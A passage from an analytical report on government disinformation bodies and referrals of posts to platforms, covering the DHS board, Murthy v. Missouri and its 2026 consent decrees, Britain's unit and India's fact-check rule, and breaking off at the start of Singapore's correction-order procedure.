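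Jankowicz told the House Judiciary Committee in 2023 that she had planned to brief Congress but Mayorkas's communications advisers had vetoed her plans, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Washington Examiner quoted the instruction she described in its headline, *Ex-disinformation chief told to 'be as vague as possible' amid board collapse*. She has an interest in blaming her superiors, but other evidence fits her account. The Georgetown Free Speech Project cites reporting that nobody had briefed congressional staff before the launch. In early May, the Associated Press reporters Seitz and Merchant wrote that there was "little credible information" about the board, which had made it "an instant target for criticism".

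### The documents from Grassley and Hawley

The two senators got the internal papers from whistleblowers. In their covering letter, they argued that the board was much more than a "working group" and that DHS had designed it as a "central hub, clearinghouse and gatekeeper" for the response to whatever it decided was disinformation.

The part about a hub is a fair reading of the charter, and "working group" did understate the board's role. But the charter did not give the board the job of deciding whether a particular statement was false. "Identifying" false information was one of four kinds of work the board would guide, and the charter doesn't specify who would decide in a given case, so the senators were right to ask DHS.

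The papers also include draft notes for a meeting on 28 April between Silvers and two Twitter executives. Silvers was to introduce the board, invite Twitter to "analytic exchanges" on domestic violent extremism and irregular migration, and ask what information the company would find useful. The notes contain no list of posts and no request to remove anything. They were unfinished, with "XX minutes" for the length of the meeting and placeholders for some participants, and the senators acknowledged that they did not know whether the meeting had taken place. The notes show that the board planned to work with platforms, including on domestic subjects, which the phrase "internal working group" did not suggest.

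The senators also repeated a whistleblower's allegation that DHS may have hired Jankowicz for her relationship with Twitter executives, and called the notes consistent with it. But the notes record only that both executives knew her, which is unremarkable since she had studied online disinformation for years.

They also worried that DHS "could be seeking an active role in coordinating the censorship of viewpoints". Their best evidence is a plan, quoted from a DHS playbook on Ukraine, to give technology companies information so that the companies could remove content "at their discretion". The worry is reasonable, but the plan describes referrals, which CISA made during the 2020 election, before anyone proposed a board, so abolishing the board would not stop them.

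### The advisory council's review

The Homeland Security Advisory Council gives the secretary outside advice. A Republican and a Democrat led its review: Michael Chertoff, homeland security secretary under George W. Bush, and Jamie Gorelick, deputy attorney general under Bill Clinton.

Their subcommittee concluded that there was "no need for a separate Disinformation Governance Board", but that the underlying work of the department's agencies was "critical". HSToday, a homeland security news site, quotes the report at length. The reasoning was that DHS can't do its job if it can't speak to the public accurately and with authority. A disaster agency, for instance, has to be able to tell people that a rumour about their drinking water is false. The subcommittee recommended several safeguards:

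- DHS should assess only whether disinformation gets in the way of tasks that the law has given it. It has no broad remit to deal with everything inaccurate.
- It should respond by publishing correct information, since it has no authority to silence or punish anyone's speech.
- It should be open about the work, communicate clearly and consistently, and emphasise its principles.
- All of the work should comply with the law and with best practice.

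The first two are good rules, and DHS might have avoided some trouble if it had briefly stated similar ones on 27 April. But none of the four would let a speaker challenge the department's judgement that a statement is false.

The subcommittee also wanted the department's intelligence office to take on part of the coordination. Curi's *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board* reports that the office would become the main channel for warnings about disinformation and pass them on to other agencies. The warnings would cover foreign influence operations, dangerously wrong health advice, and the identities of "high-volume disinformation purveyors". The board had promised in an early draft of its charter to ignore who was speaking, so the subcommittee's advice was less protective than the draft in this respect. People who disliked the board because it belonged to a security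 department had little reason to prefer an intelligence office in the same department.

### Which explanation fits the facts?

Jankowicz has emphasised different causes at different times, and both accounts are partly true. In 2022 she said that DHS should have been more open and that many of the attacks had focused on her personal life because of the "information vacuum", according to CNN's *DHS shuts down disinformation board months after its efforts were paused* (2022). In her 2025 testimony she blamed politicians and media figures who, she said, called the board a censor "entirely without evidence" and kept doing so after documents had disproved it.

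The best evidence that the launch mattered is a letter to Mayorkas on 3 May from three civil liberties groups that were open to persuasion: Protect Democracy, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute. The Department of Homeland Security (2023) released the letter under the Freedom of Information Act. The groups said they would generally welcome a board that simply made sure DHS answered disinformation campaigns with timely, accurate information, but they complained of a "confusing rollout that invited misperception and undermined trust".

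Other opponents' objections did not depend on confusion about the board. An Associated Press report on the Free Speech Center's website describes dozens of Republican lawmakers and pundits criticising the board on the day it was announced. In a letter the next day, Hawley called it "almost certainly unconstitutional", and a fact sheet would probably not have changed his mind.

Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told Ramirez Uribe and Cercone that the board's name "does sound a little ministry of truth-y". Jankowicz herself calls the board "poorly-named". Officials use "governance" to mean rules for the department's own staff, but the public could easily take a "Disinformation Governance Board" for a body that governs what people say. Officials had doubts about the name while they could still change it. In January 2022 Vinograd asked a colleague for views on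 it, and one draft used "MDM Governance Board", after the initials of misinformation, disinformation and malinformation. That name would have attracted fewer jokes, but it wouldn't have made clear what the board was allowed to do. To make that clear, DHS would have had to settle questions that the charter left open.

Critics collected old tweets by Jankowicz, the board's director. In 2016 she had shared the claim, which the senators call debunked, that Donald Trump had a secret server for communicating with a Russian bank, and wrote that it confirmed "our worst fears about Trump". She had also said people should view a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter as a "Trump campaign product", but news organisations later verified material from it. Some of the other evidence was weaker, such as a tweet Hawley quoted in which she was reporting what 50 former security officials believed about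 the laptop.

DHS answered that she was a widely acknowledged expert. That is true but beside the point, because someone who helps set the rules for handling political falsehoods needs the trust of both parties, and her record made that unlikely. But she can't be the whole explanation. DHS could have replaced her when she resigned, and two senior Republicans, John Katko and Mike Turner, objected that the board would be "a political tool to be wielded by the party in control", a fear of capture that would apply under any director.

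The board faced a hostile campaign, and some of the attacks were false. Congressman Paul Gosar wrote that the board's "sole function is to spy on American citizens". The state attorneys general suggested that DHS had created it because Elon Musk was buying Twitter, although Mayorkas had signed the charter in February and chosen the board model the previous September. Jankowicz later testified to "tens of thousands of death threats" and said that a security consultant had told her to leave her home weeks before she was due to give birth.

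DHS concluded that opponents had "grossly and intentionally mischaracterized" the board. Many had, and their campaign probably explains why the board ended so quickly. But it doesn't explain why the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight Institute, which were not part of it, also asked DHS to reconsider the board's existence.

The three groups objected in principle to putting such a board in DHS. They cited the department's illegal surveillance of a pastor who had criticised immigration policy and its gathering of intelligence on reporters. They wrote that in the wrong hands the board would be "a potent tool for government censorship and retaliation". Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised a more practical objection, telling Bloomberg Government that DHS had a very poor record of volunteering information to journalists. The attorneys general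 added that Congress had never authorised the board. The released papers include a draft bill that would have legally required CISA to track false information and share its findings with the public, but the bill doesn't mention the board.

Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union gave the best answer to the more extreme fears about the board. He said it couldn't order anyone to take down a false statement, because that would violate the First Amendment. But he thought DHS had not made a compelling case for having the board.

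The same three groups praised CISA, which is part of DHS, for rebutting claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election, so their objection in principle is narrower than it sounds. They accepted an agency correcting false claims about its own field, but a promise to protect civil liberties was not enough to make them trust a new board in a department with that record.

The board's launch and its lack of authority together seem to explain most of its collapse. No law established the board, DHS had not briefed a supporter in Congress beforehand, and the board had no past work to point to. It was also easy to give up, because FEMA, CISA and the others could carry on without it. Senator Chris Murphy defended the need for work against foreign and extremist propaganda, but DHS could do that work without the board.

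The board never judged any statements, so we can't learn from its collapse whether DHS would have judged them well. The collapse does show that people can reject such a body before it makes any mistakes, which should worry anyone planning an institution to judge AI systems.

The Wall Street Journal reported during the launch that people working against election disinformation feared the board would cost them bipartisan support. Critics continued to pursue the issue after the board was terminated. Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed to reports that officials were still pressing companies about disinformation. *Initiative #6* (2025), a hostile account of the board by the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America, says that Senator Eric Schmitt called on the Justice Department in May 2025 to investigate Jennifer Daskal, the board's former co-chair.

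## What happens when officials flag speech for others to remove?

The Disinformation Governance Board never judged a post, but other American officials had been referring posts to platforms since at least 2020. A referral leaves the final decision to the platform, which blurs who is responsible for a mistake. If a true post is removed, the official can say that the platform removed it, and the platform can say that an official called it false. American plaintiffs spent four years trying to show that officials were responsible for such removals. Their main cases settled in 2026 without a final ruling on whether anyone had broken the law.

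### How a referral works

On 12 November 2020, the conservative commentator Rogan O'Handley tweeted "Audit every California ballot" and claimed that election fraud was rampant nationwide. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes the tweet from the later court ruling. Five days after the tweet, by O'Handley's account, someone in California's Office of Elections Cybersecurity sent the tweet to Twitter through a special portal. The official objected that it "ignores the fact that we do audits", according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Wins Appeal Over ‘Censorship’ of Election Fraud Post* (2023). Twitter suspended O'Handley's account in 2021 after he repeatedly posted that the election was rigged.

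The claim about rampant fraud could be checked, but the call for an audit is a political demand, which can't be false. The office also belonged to California's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, so it was complaining about criticism of its own work, though the complaint could still have been right.

Goldman (2023), in *Government Submissions to a Trusted Flagger Program Aren't Unconstitutional Jawboning*, reports that Twitter had opened its portal to election officials in 38 states. California's office flagged nearly 300 posts and boasted of a 98% success rate. This figure measures how often Twitter agreed with the office, not how often the office was right. The rate could be high because the flags were very accurate or because Twitter trusted officials without checking. Platforms did sometimes refuse, since the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruling in *State of Missouri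 v. Biden* (2023) says the FBI's flags led to removals only about half the time. To find out who was right, someone would have to check a sample of the flagged posts, including those that stayed up.

O'Handley sued, and Judge Watford (2023) summarised his argument as a claim that Twitter and the state had acted in concert to censor him. O'Handley lost because he had not shown that California coerced Twitter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which filed a brief in the case, argued that Twitter had made its own editorial decision and that holding it liable would probably violate its free speech rights.

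Defenders of referrals say officials are only passing on information. This argument is most convincing when the official plainly knows whether the post is true. For instance, the FBI flagged some posts that gave the wrong polling hours, and a voter who believes such a post may lose the chance to vote. A ban on reporting such posts would protect hardly any valuable speech.

The defence is weaker when the platform can't check the official's claim and doesn't try. During the pandemic, one platform told the CDC, the US public health agency, that it would be able to remove several claims "as soon as the CDC debunks them". The company still chose its own rules but relied on the government to decide which statements broke them.

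Even internal documents may not settle who was to blame for a removal. Twitter banned Alex Berenson, a former New York Times reporter and prominent Covid vaccine sceptic, in August 2021. He sued the company and obtained its records, which showed that White House officials had asked in April why it hadn't removed him. But DiResta (2026) points out in *Settlements-as-Spin* that Twitter had told the White House he had broken no rules. The complaint closest to the ban came from Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US drug regulator who was by then a private citizen and on the board of Pfizer. The morning after the ban, senior Twitter executives were saying it should not have happened. The White House's pressure may have made Twitter more willing to act on Gottlieb's complaint, or it may have made no difference.

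Berenson at least had the records, but a platform can act on a referral without telling the speaker that an official was involved, and speakers can't answer a complaint they don't know about.

### CISA and the 2020 election

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called its referrals "switchboarding" because it forwarded other people's complaints. The Center for Internet Security's *After Action Report* (2021) describes how the center, CISA and two national associations of state election officials together gave local officials a way to report misinformation about voting.

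The Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group* describes one complaint in a related system. On 4 November 2020, the day after the election, an employee of Georgia's Secretary of State opened a ticket about a tweet on mail-in ballots. The ticket went to Twitter, Facebook, TikTok, the Center for Internet Security and, apparently, a CISA task force. Twitter later removed the tweet. With so many recipients, nobody can tell from the ticket whether CISA's involvement affected Twitter's decision.

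According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), CISA's messages typically carried a disclaimer that it would not reward or punish a company for how it responded, so an ordinary CISA referral is hard to read as a threat. But the Fifth Circuit found that CISA also told platforms whether the forwarded claims were true and pushed for stricter rules on election posts.

CISA's legal authority for this work was doubtful, and people on both sides of the argument nearly agreed on this. The Election Integrity Partnership also reported posts to platforms in 2020. Its *EIP Final Report* stated that no federal agency had a focus on, or authority over, election misinformation from domestic sources, and concluded that outside groups should fill the gap. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, produced under Republican chairman Ted Cruz, also argues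 that CISA had no such authority, and accuses it of essentially outsourcing the work to those groups. The report is openly partisan, with "Thought Police" in its subtitle, but it has a good case on the question of authority, because a federal agency doesn't gain the right to provide a service just because local election officials find it useful.

CISA stopped switchboarding in mid-2022. A CNN report carried by the broadcaster KRDO found that the agency was still not forwarding complaints during the 2024 election, although officials from both parties had used the service in 2020. CISA can no longer cause a false alarm by forwarding a complaint, but a county official who finds a post with the wrong polling date now has less help getting it corrected.

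### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in May 2022. Five social media users joined them: three doctors who had questioned pandemic policies, the owner of the news site Gateway Pundit, and the health activist Jill Hines. The plaintiffs asked the courts to stop officials from pressuring the platforms, but did not sue the platforms themselves.

Their strongest evidence concerned the White House. One official told a platform to take down a post "ASAP". Another, annoyed that Facebook had not removed a popular post, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". A colleague wrote that the White House was considering its "options on what to do about it". Officials also publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. A company could reasonably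 take such messages more seriously than a county clerk's note about polling hours.

In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, in Louisiana, ruled that officials had probably violated the First Amendment. He barred several agencies from even "encouraging" platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit thought this went too far, because the government is allowed to try to persuade people, and found that nine of his ten prohibitions risked banning lawful conduct. It kept a narrower order against two kinds of behaviour:

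- **Coercion** means getting a platform to act by suggesting that some punishment will follow if it refuses.
- **Significant encouragement** means taking such an active part in a platform's decisions that officials have meaningful control over them.

The judges found that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably both coerced platforms and significantly encouraged them to remove posts, and that the CDC and CISA had probably only significantly encouraged them. They cleared the State Department, which had explained foreign propagandists' methods to platforms without flagging particular posts.

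The line between persuasion and control is hard to apply. In September 2023, the same three judges left CISA out of their order, but in October they replaced the relevant paragraph and found that the agency had probably broken the law. Techdirt's *5th Circuit Continues To 5th Circuit* (2023) compares the two versions. An official trying to stay within the law would have struggled to tell from them where the limit was.

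In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–3, ruling that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake needed to bring a case. Because they wanted an order restricting future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of a particular defendant's actions. By the time they sued, the officials' contact with platforms had mostly subsided.

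Their past restrictions were also hard to trace to officials, because platforms had their own reasons to act. Facebook started limiting the reach of Hines's pages in October 2020, before Biden took office. Hines still had the best case. In May 2022, about a year after the CDC warned Facebook about unsubstantiated claims of new side effects, Facebook restricted her account over an article about increased rates of myocarditis (heart inflammation) in vaccinated teenagers. The Court found no evidence that the CDC had ever put myocarditis on its list, and by 2022 health authorities accepted it as a rare side effect of some Covid vaccines. If the article was accurate, Facebook's action was a false alarm, and nobody can say whether the CDC's warning contributed to it.

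Platforms' automated filters made mistakes too. The Wyoming Department of Health had trouble getting its public health messages past Facebook's algorithms, according to a court order described in Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

The Supreme Court wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous". For example, he had concluded that Twitter created a fast channel for "censorship requests" because the White House sent it so many demands, but the document he cited was about a fake account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter. He had also counted statements by members of Congress, who were not defendants, as evidence that the defendants had called for censorship.

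The Court accepted that the officials had "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices". It did not decide whether they had acted legally, and it expressed no view on when pressure becomes illegal.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by two colleagues. In the extract published by National Review, he warned that a coercive campaign may now succeed if officials carry it out "with enough sophistication". He thought Hines only had to show that one predictable effect of White House pressure was a change in Facebook's policies that affected her. The majority answered that he had drawn connections that Hines had not.

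Alito was right that officials who persuade a platform to change its rules can affect thousands of people without ever mentioning them, so no individual will find a referral that names them. The majority conceded that platforms might still be enforcing rules that began under government pressure, but replied that an order against the officials would not help because the platforms would be free to keep the rules. Someone with a real grievance about such a rule may therefore have no useful case to bring.

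### The Global Engagement Center

The State Department's Global Engagement Center was responsible for countering foreign propaganda abroad, but critics accused it of harming American news outlets by means even less direct than a referral.

In 2021 the Center gave a $100,000 award to the Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates news outlets for advertisers. It also listed NewsGuard, the rating company, in Disinfo Cloud, an online directory of tools. Both organisations had given poor ratings to The Daily Wire and The Federalist, two conservative American outlets. In December 2023 the outlets and the state of Texas sued. They argued that the ratings had driven away advertisers and reduced the outlets' reach, and that the government was responsible because it had supported the raters.

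The government replied that the Center had "never funded, promoted, nor encouraged" technology aimed at these outlets or other Americans. According to *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026), NewsGuard declared that no State Department money had paid for its ratings of American media, and the outlets answered that the Center had still promoted NewsGuard and that money for the Index's infrastructure had supported all of the Index's work.

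A grant for foreign work can free up money for domestic work, so the outlets' argument had some merit. Taken far enough, though, that argument would make the government responsible for nearly everything its grantees do. The outlets also needed to show that advertisers had left because of the ratings rather than, say, a dislike of political controversy. The court had let the case proceed despite the government's motion to dismiss, but no judge decided whether the outlets could prove any of this.

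Politicians closed the Center before a court could rule on it. Congress ended its funding in late 2024, and the Biden administration moved staff to a new office whose name included the EU's term "Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference." Secretary of State Marco Rubio abolished that office in April 2025. In September, the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented the outlets, announced that the State Department was dismantling what remained (NCLA, 2025).

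### The terms of the 2026 consent decrees

Both cases ended in consent decrees, which are settlements that a court approves and can enforce. The parties in the Missouri case agreed to theirs in March 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, *Consent Decree*, 2026). Two weeks later, a judge signed the decree that settled the outlets' case (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, *Consent Decree*, 2026).

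| | Missouri v. Biden | Daily Wire v. State Department |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 |
| Who must obey | The Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA | The State Department, its contractors and agents |
| Whose speech | The plaintiffs' posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube | Americans and US media outlets |
| Main ban | Threatening platforms to get posts suppressed; directing or vetoing their decisions | Using, funding or promoting tools meant to suppress, demonetise or fact-check protected speech |
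| Monitoring | No regular reports; plaintiffs must identify a violation | Annual compliance letters to the two outlets; staff training in 2030 and 2035 |
| Ends | March 2036 | 31 January 2036 |

The Missouri decree is weak. It leaves out the White House and the FBI, although the Fifth Circuit had found that both probably coerced platforms. The three agencies it covers may still give companies information and tell them that a post is false, as long as they don't threaten punishment. CISA could therefore resume referrals at any time, even about the plaintiffs' own posts. If an agency does make a threat, the plaintiffs must first give it fifteen business days to correct it. After that, the court can only order the agency to withdraw the statement, and can't make the platform restore a post.

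The State Department accepted much stricter terms. It may not fund a tool intended for fact-checking Americans' protected speech, and the decree's definition of fact-checking includes discrediting a statement for an "alleged lack of context". That definition seems broad enough to cover an AI model built to check American news. The decree exempts crowdsourced systems such as Community Notes on X, tools that only confirm where content came from, and the government's own speech. The department may also keep using tools internally against foreign threats.

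The Daily Wire told its readers that the annual reports would let it and The Federalist monitor the State Department. Both are private companies with a grievance against the department, so they should be attentive but not impartial. They also can't enforce the decree on anyone else's behalf. The department's promise extends to American newspapers that weren't part of the lawsuit, but those newspapers can't use the decree to enforce it.

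### What the settlements don't establish

Neither decree contains a ruling that officials violated the Constitution. The parties to the Missouri decree agreed that it is not evidence or an admission about any allegation in the case. The other decree has no such clause, but it describes the suppression of articles as something the outlets "allege".

These settlements are very little help in judging the strength of the case, because the government had come to side with the plaintiffs. A settlement is usually more informative because the defendant gives up something it would rather keep. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order accusing the previous administration of censorship, and the Missouri decree opens by quoting it. Two of the original plaintiffs had left the case because they took jobs in his administration, one of them as head of the National Institutes of Health.

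Senator Eric Schmitt brought Missouri v. Biden as Missouri's attorney general. His office's announcement, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), says the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans, but the settlement reached no such conclusion. The Justice Department called the State Department's practices "unlawful", though no judge had ruled that they were.

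Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, whose state was a plaintiff, made a better argument to O'Neil (2026), in *Consent Decree Marks Final Defeat of 'Orwellian' Biden 'Censorship Regime'*. She said the government had used its power to threaten platforms' Section 230 immunity, which they value highly. Officials talked publicly about changing that law, and a court ruling on the merits would have had to decide whether this was a threat or ordinary politics. The outlets' lead lawyer, Margot Cleveland, wrote in The Federalist that internal documents show the Center rarely distinguished between foreign and domestic speech. She works for one of the plaintiffs and represented both. If the documents do show this, they are stronger evidence than the decree, but no judge has ruled on what they prove.

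Critics of the settlements have a stake too. DiResta worked on the Election Integrity Partnership's research at Stanford, which its critics portray as part of the censorship. She argues that the Missouri decree lets the agencies keep doing what they actually did. *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory*, from Techdirt, a technology site long hostile to the lawsuit, says the decree forbids only things for which the Supreme Court found no evidence. That goes too far, because the Court found that the plaintiffs could not connect the restrictions they faced to officials well enough to get an order, and it didn't decide whether the White House's emails were threats.

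Techdirt is more persuasive about the present. In 2025 the Justice Department under Pam Bondi demanded that Apple remove an app called ICEBlock from its store, and Bondi announced that Apple had done so. The administration was openly pressuring a technology company, after condemning its predecessor for doing the same. Neither decree covers the demand, because neither binds the Justice Department.

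In May 2026 the government also paid Berenson $150,000, although a judge had already dismissed his claims against federal officials. The Justice Department (2026) said the settlement "proves such injustices are over". DiResta replies that the settlement proves only what the current administration believes. She still thinks Berenson should have been allowed to keep his account, and she supports a law requiring the government to disclose its requests to technology companies.

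DiResta also worries that AI systems will mistake the decrees' official language for a court's findings. The worry is realistic, because even reference works get the case wrong. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* places the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling after the January 2025 executive order, which would make it look as if the Court had ignored the president's admission. A chatbot that summarised the entry faithfully would repeat the mistake.

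### Britain's referral unit

Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit has never faced a lawsuit on the scale of Murthy, so outsiders have learned about it mostly from records requests and questions in Parliament. In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published records that people had obtained about themselves and about the government's work on disinformation. The records showed that the unit and the Cabinet Office's separate Rapid Response Unit had logged criticism of pandemic policy by politicians, academics and journalists, including the Conservative MP David Davis and the newspaper columnist Peter Hitchens.

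The government replied that it looked for trends and narratives and did not track individuals. It added that the Counter Disinformation Unit was not allowed to refer posts by journalists or politicians to platforms. Both sides may be describing the same work, since a report on a popular argument will mention the people making it, but the distinction won't much reassure a critic named in a government file on disinformation. The records are good evidence that officials treated some legitimate criticism as relevant to their work on disinformation, but much weaker evidence that officials got it removed.

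The ban on referring journalists and politicians protects people who have a platform and can object publicly if a post disappears. It doesn't cover a nurse or a parent with two hundred followers, who is less likely to discover a referral and has fewer ways to complain about it.

MPs on the Commons culture committee called for an independent review of the unit, now called the National Security Online Information Team. It made 180 referrals in 2024, a small number for a whole country, which suggests that it is not trying to police everyday argument. But that number, like California's success rate, does not measure accuracy. To judge that, an outsider would need to see the posts, the reasons for referring them and the platforms' decisions, with private details removed.

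When the government defines the remit of its planned National Centre for Information Defence, it will have to decide whether the centre can refer posts for removal and whether the people who posted them will find out.

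## What happens when a government's verdict is binding in law?

A platform can ignore a referral, but India, Singapore and Malaysia each made rules that attached legal consequences to an official finding that a statement was false. Indian judges struck down their government's rule before anyone could use it. Singapore's ministers have issued well over a hundred orders under its law. Malaysia's law lasted less than two years. Police investigated several people under it, including one who became prime minister about a week later.

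### India's rule on the government's own business

On 6 April 2023 India's technology ministry amended its rules for online platforms. A new clause required platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to keep posts about "any business of the Central Government" off their services if a government fact-check unit had identified them as "fake or false or misleading" (quoted in full by Justice Gautam Patel in *Kunal Kamra vs Union Of India*, 2024).

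The clause relied on platforms' legal immunity. Under section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, a platform isn't liable for what its users post, provided it takes due care. A platform that kept a post up after the unit had ruled against it risked losing that protection, and could then be sued or prosecuted over the post.

The government could already block posts under section 69A of the same Act, but it had to record its reasons in writing, follow a set procedure, and act only on listed grounds such as national security and public order. Falsehood is not one of those grounds, so the government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, argued that section 69A was inadequate against false news. Opponents thought the government was getting around the section's conditions by frightening platforms into removing posts that it had no power to block.

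Kunal Kamra, a stand-up comedian who jokes about politics, challenged the clause in the Bombay High Court. The Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines filed their own petitions.

### From the split decision to the Supreme Court

The government promised in April 2023 that it would not name a fact-check unit for the time being, and it extended the promise eleven times. On 31 January 2024 the two judges disagreed on every point. Patel would have struck the clause down, while Justice Neela Gokhale upheld it, so the case went to a third judge, Atul Chandurkar.

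On 11 March Chandurkar refused to suspend the clause while he considered it. Nine days later the government gave the job to the fact-check unit of the Press Information Bureau (PIB), its press office. The Supreme Court blocked the appointment the next day in *Editors Guild of India Versus Union of India & Ors* (2024). It expressed no view on who was right but said the case raised "serious constitutional questions". A general election was approaching, and a lawyer for the challengers had warned that voters would be left with "a singularity of truth".

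In the Bombay High Court case *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024), Chandurkar agreed with Patel on 20 September 2024, and the court declared the amendment unconstitutional six days later. Gokhale had voted to uphold it, but was one of the two judges who had to pronounce the result.

On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court excused the government's 400-day delay in appealing, agreed to hear the appeal and gave the other side four weeks to reply, according to The Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal* (2026). But the court refused to suspend the Bombay judgment, so the clause has no legal force unless the Supreme Court revives it.

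The government may still get part of what it wants. Chief Justice Surya Kant complained at the hearing about how "dangerously" some platforms behave and mentioned fake messages about the army. Informist's *SC refuses stay on HC fact-check unit order* (2026) quotes him as preferring that the Supreme Court "lays down the law". Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023* reports that he also said any system would need clearly defined safeguards, and that the judges plan to set out their own principles for curbing misinformation online.

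### A judge in its own cause

The challengers argued that the clause broke the old legal principle that no one may judge their own case, because a unit inside the government would rule on criticism of the government. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) predicted that government appointees would probably fill the whole unit. The challengers also objected that the clause gave people no opportunity to defend their posts.

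Suppose a newspaper reports that a ministry has undercounted deaths in a heatwave, and the ministry stands by its figure. The unit would have to rule for either the newspaper or another part of its own government. It might rule honestly, but the newspaper's readers would have no particular reason to think so.

Mehta replied that somebody has to deal with fakes and that the unit would only "detect" falsehood, not be the final arbiter of it. If someone sued a platform over a post, the platform could still argue in court that the post was true, and a judge would make the final decision. Gokhale thought the challenge was premature because it rested on fears that officials would misuse the rule. SFLC.in's *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India WP(L) 9792/ 2023*, a summary by an Indian digital rights group, says she also thought that access to authentic information was in the public interest.

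Mehta's argument works for some posts. If a forged circular announces that the banks will close for a week, the ministry named on the letterhead can quickly settle the matter, and its interest in the answer hardly matters. But the clause covered all of the government's business, including its death tolls and unemployment figures, where officials have the best information and the strongest motive to misrepresent it. For these, the government can publish its evidence and let people compare, as the PIB was already doing on social media without any power over platforms.

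The clause also protected only the central government. As Darius Khambata, one of the challengers' lawyers, told the Supreme Court, nobody had justified a special unit for the government's business alone. An opposition party harmed by an equally damaging lie would have had no such unit to turn to.

Patel also made a broader argument. Verdictum's *Bombay HC Delivers Split Verdict On Pleas Against IT Rules Amendment* quotes him as finding it "unthinkable that any one entity", whether the government or anyone else, could decide alone what is false. Taken literally, this would rule out an independent commission too. He didn't need to go that far, because the government's interest in the answer was reason enough to rule against this unit.

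### "Misleading", and what the speaker knew

The clause did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading". Patel wrote, "Anything could be said to be 'fake'. 'Misleading' is entirely subjective." The first sentence is an exaggeration, since a forged circular is fake in the ordinary sense. The second is closer to the truth. An article can mislead by leaving something out, and people who disagree about a policy will usually disagree about what an article on it should have included. Chandurkar concluded that the undefined words were vague and too broad.

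The best reply was that the rule targeted only deliberate lies, but that depended on how one long sentence was read. The rule already told platforms to keep out anything that "knowingly and intentionally communicates" patently false or misleading information. The 2023 amendment added, after the word "or", information about government business that the unit had identified as fake. If "knowingly and intentionally" also applies to the words after "or", the rule doesn't cover honest mistakes. Otherwise, the unit's opinion alone determines whether platforms must keep out information about government business, even when the person sharing it believes it.

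Gokhale read the rule the first way and upheld it with four limits, which the Supreme Court later summarised:

- A platform that hears from the unit need only add a disclaimer to the post.
- The rule applies only if there was actual malice, meaning knowledge that the statement was false and reckless disregard for the truth.
- It applies only on the grounds for which India's constitution allows limits on speech, such as public order and defamation.
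- If a platform does block the post, the existing procedure for blocking still applies.

The text of the rule contains none of these limits, which would have made it fairly mild. They came from assurances Mehta gave in court, and Khambata argued that Gokhale had rewritten the rule to save it. Chandurkar held that "knowingly and intentionally" does not apply to the part about government business, and that neither a generous reading nor a concession by the government could save it.

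The second limit would also have been hard to apply, because a ministry's records don't reveal what the person who posted something believed.

### Why platforms would not have fought

No platform challenged the rule, and both sides thought this helped their case. Mehta cited it in the rule's defence. Khambata said this was to be expected, because a platform guided by commercial interest would take a post down rather than risk losing its immunity.

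Khambata's explanation is more convincing. One post is worth almost nothing to a large platform, while a lawsuit is expensive even if the platform wins. The post's author cares about it but had no part in the procedure that Mehta offered as a safeguard. That procedure began only if a platform kept the post up and somebody sued the platform. If the platform deleted the post, there would be no lawsuit in which to prove it true. Patel called platforms a "vulnerable segment" for this reason, and Chandurkar agreed that the rule would have a chilling effect, meaning people would hold back lawful speech for fear of the consequences.

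### The Press Information Bureau's own mistakes

The unit that the government chose had been publishing verdicts since 2019, and some were wrong. In December 2020 it labelled a genuine recruitment notice from the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, as fake. This should have been the easiest kind of case, because the unit only had to ask another part of the same government. If the clause had been in force, a platform would have risked its immunity by leaving the notice online.

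Another verdict is harder to classify. In May 2020, during the Covid lockdown, a video showed a toddler beside the body of his mother, a migrant worker who had died on a long train journey. The unit rejected the claim that hunger and thirst had killed her and said she had already been ill. Relatives told the Indian fact-checking site Alt News that she had not been ill. The unit may have been right about the cause of death, but the government ran the trains, so it had an interest in the answer.

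These cases don't give an error rate, and many of the unit's targets are ordinary scams and forgeries. The unit continues to publish without binding powers. For example, a Delhi High Court order (2026) mentions a clarification the unit issued on 10 June 2026 about social media claims concerning a visit by a government minister, Kiren Rijiju.

### How a Singapore correction order works

Singapore's ministers judge claims about their own departments too, but the law gives the recipient of an order a direct route to a court. Under POFMA, a correction order goes through these steps:

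1. A minister decides that a statement is false and that acting on it is in the public interest. The Act defines both terms broadly. "False" includes misleading, "whether wholly or in part", and the public interest includes preventing a loss of public confidence in the government.
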